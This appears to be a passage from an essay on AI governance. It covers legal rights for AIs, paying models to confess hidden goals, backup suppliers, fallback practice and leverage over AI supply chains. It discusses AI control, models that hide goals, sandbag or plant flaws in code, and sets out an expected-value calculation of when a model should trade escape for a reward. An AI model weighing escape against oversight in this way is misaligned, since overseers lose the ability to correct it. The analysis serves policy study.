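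They would also attach duties to the rights. An AI might lose money, or its permission to trade, if it bought weapons or political influence, or if it improved itself without human oversight. It might have to keep records of how it used its computers and give regulators copies of its weights. An AI that can own things has something to lose, so fines could influence it in a way they can't today.

Ordinary fines based on harm done would be too small, because an AI that secretly doubled its abilities might not have hurt anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI escape control. But regulators would first have to discover the violation, and Mohseni warns that they shouldn't rely on AI monitors drawn from the population being monitored.

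A free AI might not get rich. If many copies of similar models competed for the same work, they would bid their pay down to roughly the cost of their computing, like Agent A and its imitators. That would make AI wealth less of a worry, but it would also weaken the case for rights, because an AI that earns barely enough to keep running has little to lose by fighting.

### Freedom and payment in return for honesty

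In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett recommends legal freedoms for AIs as an alternative to "AI control", a research programme that aims to prevent AI systems with different goals from escaping or overriding safety measures. He associates this programme with the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. Barnett argues that an AI has less reason to deceive people or hide its plans if it can pursue its goals openly within the law than if it can gain independence only by escaping.

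Freedom would reduce an AI's reward for lying but not remove it. An AI that wanted more than the law allowed would still benefit from hiding this, as human criminals do. The freedoms would also be expensive for the company that trained the AI, because the company would lose some or all of the AI's work. Salib and Goldstein doubt that companies would give their obsolete systems bank accounts unless the law required it.

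Some AI safety researchers have proposed smaller deals that wouldn't require new laws. A company could promise a model computing time, or a donation to a cause it chose, in return for doing safety research honestly or revealing that its goals differ from the company's. Suppose a model thinks it has a 5% chance of escaping and values escape at 100, so staying silent is worth 5 to it. If the company offers a reward worth 8 for confessing, the model should accept only when it thinks the company is more than about 63% likely to keep its promise.

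A company that offers a model a reward for confessing to dangerous goals might struggle to make the offer believable, because the model can't sue and has no way to check whether the offer is genuine. Companies often test models with invented situations, and a model that has read about such tests might reasonably assume the reward is invented too. The promise would be easier to believe if an independent trustee held the money. The company would also have to avoid paying for false confessions, since a model with harmless goals could claim to have dangerous ones. It could reward only evidence that its researchers could check, such as a hidden flaw the model had put in their code.

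These payments are small compared with the damage from a disaster, but they work best on a model that doubts it could escape. The required payment rises with the chance of escape. At a 50% chance, the same model would have to be offered at least 50, even if it trusted the company completely.

### Second suppliers and work without AI

People can also improve their position without giving AI systems anything. The simplest way is to keep a second supplier, which weakens premise 4, the claim that people who rely on a service lose out when it is switched off. In the earlier example, a user of the free assistant would lose $56 a year by moving to a rival, but $320 if there were none.

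A second supplier costs money even when nobody needs it. Suppose a hospital would lose $5 million if it suddenly had to stop using its AI, but only $1 million if another company's system was ready. If there is a 5% chance of a sudden stop each year, the second system saves an average of $200,000 a year and is worth buying if it costs less than that. It also benefits everyone else, because a regulator can order a shutdown more easily if hospitals can keep working. The hospital has no reason to pay for that benefit, so it may spend too little unless the law requires more.

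Two suppliers are not much safer than one if both use the same model, since a single fault could stop both. Using suppliers with different models protects people only against the loss of one system, and leaves them just as dependent on AI in general.

To reduce that dependence, people need to have a way to work without AI and to practise it. A tax office, for example, could do without AI for one working day a month. If its staff got 20% less done on that day, the office would lose about 1% of its annual output. It would probably lose more output in the first few attempts, as staff discovered which records only the AI could find, but discovering this in practice would be much less harmful than discovering it during a real shutdown.

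Skills are harder to preserve because practice can harm the people being served. The doctors at the Polish endoscopy centres might keep more of their skill if they did some examinations without AI, but they could miss growths that the AI would have found. They could examine each patient unaided first and then look again with the AI, but that would take longer, so the centres would need more staff or treat fewer patients. Flight simulators solve the same problem for pilots, and realistic practice cases might solve part of it for doctors.

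These measures make an organization slightly less efficient in normal times, and a competitor that skips them can charge less. Voluntary fallbacks are therefore likely to disappear gradually, without anyone deciding that they are unnecessary. Governments already require hospitals to have backup generators for much the same reason, and could also require them to practise working without AI.

### Tracking what AI still needs

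Fallbacks reduce people's need for AI but don't affect AI's need for people. Mohseni recommends directly monitoring how much AI needs people, which would require something like the map of automation that Cotra wants. Companies would have to reveal factory details they would rather keep secret, and inspectors would have to visit mines and chip plants in many countries.

Estimating how long each site could keep running if its workers went home, and occasionally testing the estimate at one site, would be more useful than just counting workers. A chip factory with 3,000 staff might depend on people less than one with ten technicians whom nobody could replace. Monitoring doesn't weaken any of the four premises by itself, but people would know from it when premise 2 was about to fail. If that premise failed, they would lose their reason to expect an indifferent AI to keep trading.

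It could also improve decisions about when to halt development. Mohseni advises against basing those decisions on capability alone, since an AI might pretend to be weak. A limit could be added on how much of AI's supply chain may run without people.

### Settling terms while people have leverage

Mohseni also wants people to keep the ability to harm AI's interests, since this would be their only leverage if AI stopped needing them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. The system wouldn't have to be certain to work, because even a fair chance of losing its chip supply would make attacking people less attractive to an AI. This supports the argument's conclusion that the AI does better by serving people than by fighting them.

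Such a system would be dangerous to own. If it could destroy production worth $1 trillion and had a 0.1% chance each year of going off by mistake, the expected loss from accidents would be $1 billion a year. Terrorists or a hostile government might also try to trigger it. Salib and Goldstein expect its use to harm people only modestly, because most ordinary computing doesn't need advanced AI chips. That would become less true as hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on AI, and an AI might then doubt that people would carry out the threat. The threat would be more believable if people had practised using fallbacks.

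People who expect to lose their leverage over AI can make the most of it by exchanging it for something that lasts. Mohseni recommends that, while people can still halt AI development, they build devices that commit AI to future terms, because AI would have more bargaining power in a later negotiation. The human-run electricity supply mentioned earlier would be one such device, although data centres that couldn't run for long without human operators would be more expensive and less reliable.

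Terms set early could also be bad. People might ask for too little because they underestimated what AI would produce, or set limits that prevented useful medical research. Companies and governments would first have to agree among themselves, and those that expected to lead in AI development would have the least reason to sign.

Governments would also have to decide who should benefit from the terms, since a treaty on chips might mainly enrich the countries and companies that make them. They could require chipmakers and data centre owners to give every citizen a small share of their profits. The current owners of these businesses would lose some income, but people whose work AI no longer needed would still have a claim on what it produced, as long as somebody could enforce that claim.
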